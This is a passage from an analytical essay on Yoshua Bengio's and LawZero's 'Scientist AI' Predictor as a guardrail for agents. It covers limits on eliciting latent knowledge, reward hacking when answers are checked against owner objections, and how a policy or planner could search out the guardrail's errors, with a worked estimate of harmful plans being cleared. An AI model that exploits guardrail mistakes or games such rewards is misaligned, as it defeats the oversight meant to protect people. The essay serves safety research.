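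Bengio says in his talk that "we're not actually solving the ELK challenge". He can't completely rule out that the meaning of a latent variable drifts, though he has arguments that it shouldn't. He argues that safety doesn't require a full solution. With enough data and computation, he says, the Predictor might fail to reveal something it could deduce, but its confident answers would be trustworthy, and the system can refuse whenever it isn't confident. This doesn't solve the problem for intentions, because a confident answer about what the owner "wants" is useful only if "wants" means the same thing in that answer as it does to the owner.

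A designer could avoid some of the problem by asking about events that people can later observe, such as "The owner will object on finding these papers in the bin." Later records would show whether such statements were true, so researchers could check whether the Predictor's probabilities are calibrated. The framework requires statements that are definitely true or false, and these would qualify even when the owner has forgotten the papers and has no settled wish about them. But this approach invites reward hacking, since an owner who never notices the loss won't object.

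### A policy that looks for the Predictor's mistakes

Bengio agrees that an agent trained separately could learn to defeat the guardrail. Every neural network makes some mistakes, and the agent would find situations in which the guardrail gives the wrong answer, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. He told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless".

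Even a search with no training can find harmful plans that the Predictor wrongly clears. Suppose the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, and a planner submits 1,000 harmful plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is cleared is about 63%. If the planner then picks the cleared plan with the best score, it may well pick a harmful one.

His solution is to train the policy and the guardrail together as one network. The developers would control both sides and could stop the policy from being optimised too hard where the guardrail is uncertain. This should help against errors the system can recognise as doubtful, but it helps much less if the guardrail is confidently wrong. The experiments on exploited judges show that training can make confident errors common.

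It is also unclear whether the theorem covers joint training. The argument that the Predictor is safe depends on training that ignores consequences, while a policy has to learn which actions achieve a goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor itself through live interaction and feedback on outcomes would fall outside the setting they analysed. Bengio plans for the policy to learn from recorded experience instead, by predicting which actions led to which results. That may preserve the argument, but a shared network would still need its own proof. In the earlier interview, he said that the same kind of mathematics gives similar guarantees for an agent. The paper does not prove this and leaves agents for later work.

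### What LawZero has built

The July 2026 paper contains definitions, requirements and proofs, but no experiments. In an undated overview in *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. They also list an unsolved problem. To predict the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for them, the Predictor must estimate what would happen if it gave a different answer from the one it would actually give, and nobody yet knows how to ensure these estimates are accurate.

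In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said LawZero had yet to build the Predictor. LawZero planned first to release the software that relabels the data, and then a small guardrail, possibly made by fine-tuning an existing open model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, but the guarantee requires a randomly initialised network, so it wouldn't apply to a fine-tuned model. LawZero also planned to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data.

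In some preliminary work, almost any fine-tuning lowered the benchmark scores of most open models. Bengio thought this was probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmarks. The lower scores make it hard to tell whether the new training objective reduces any real ability. He expected the agent to take "more years than months", and said that a competitive one would need more computing power than LawZero could pay for.

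The comparisons he described would measure honesty, deception and general ability. They could show that the Predictor gives less misleading answers than a language model without showing whether it is better at estimating what a particular person wants. Testing that would require comparing its estimates with a record of what people wanted, and language models still need the same test.
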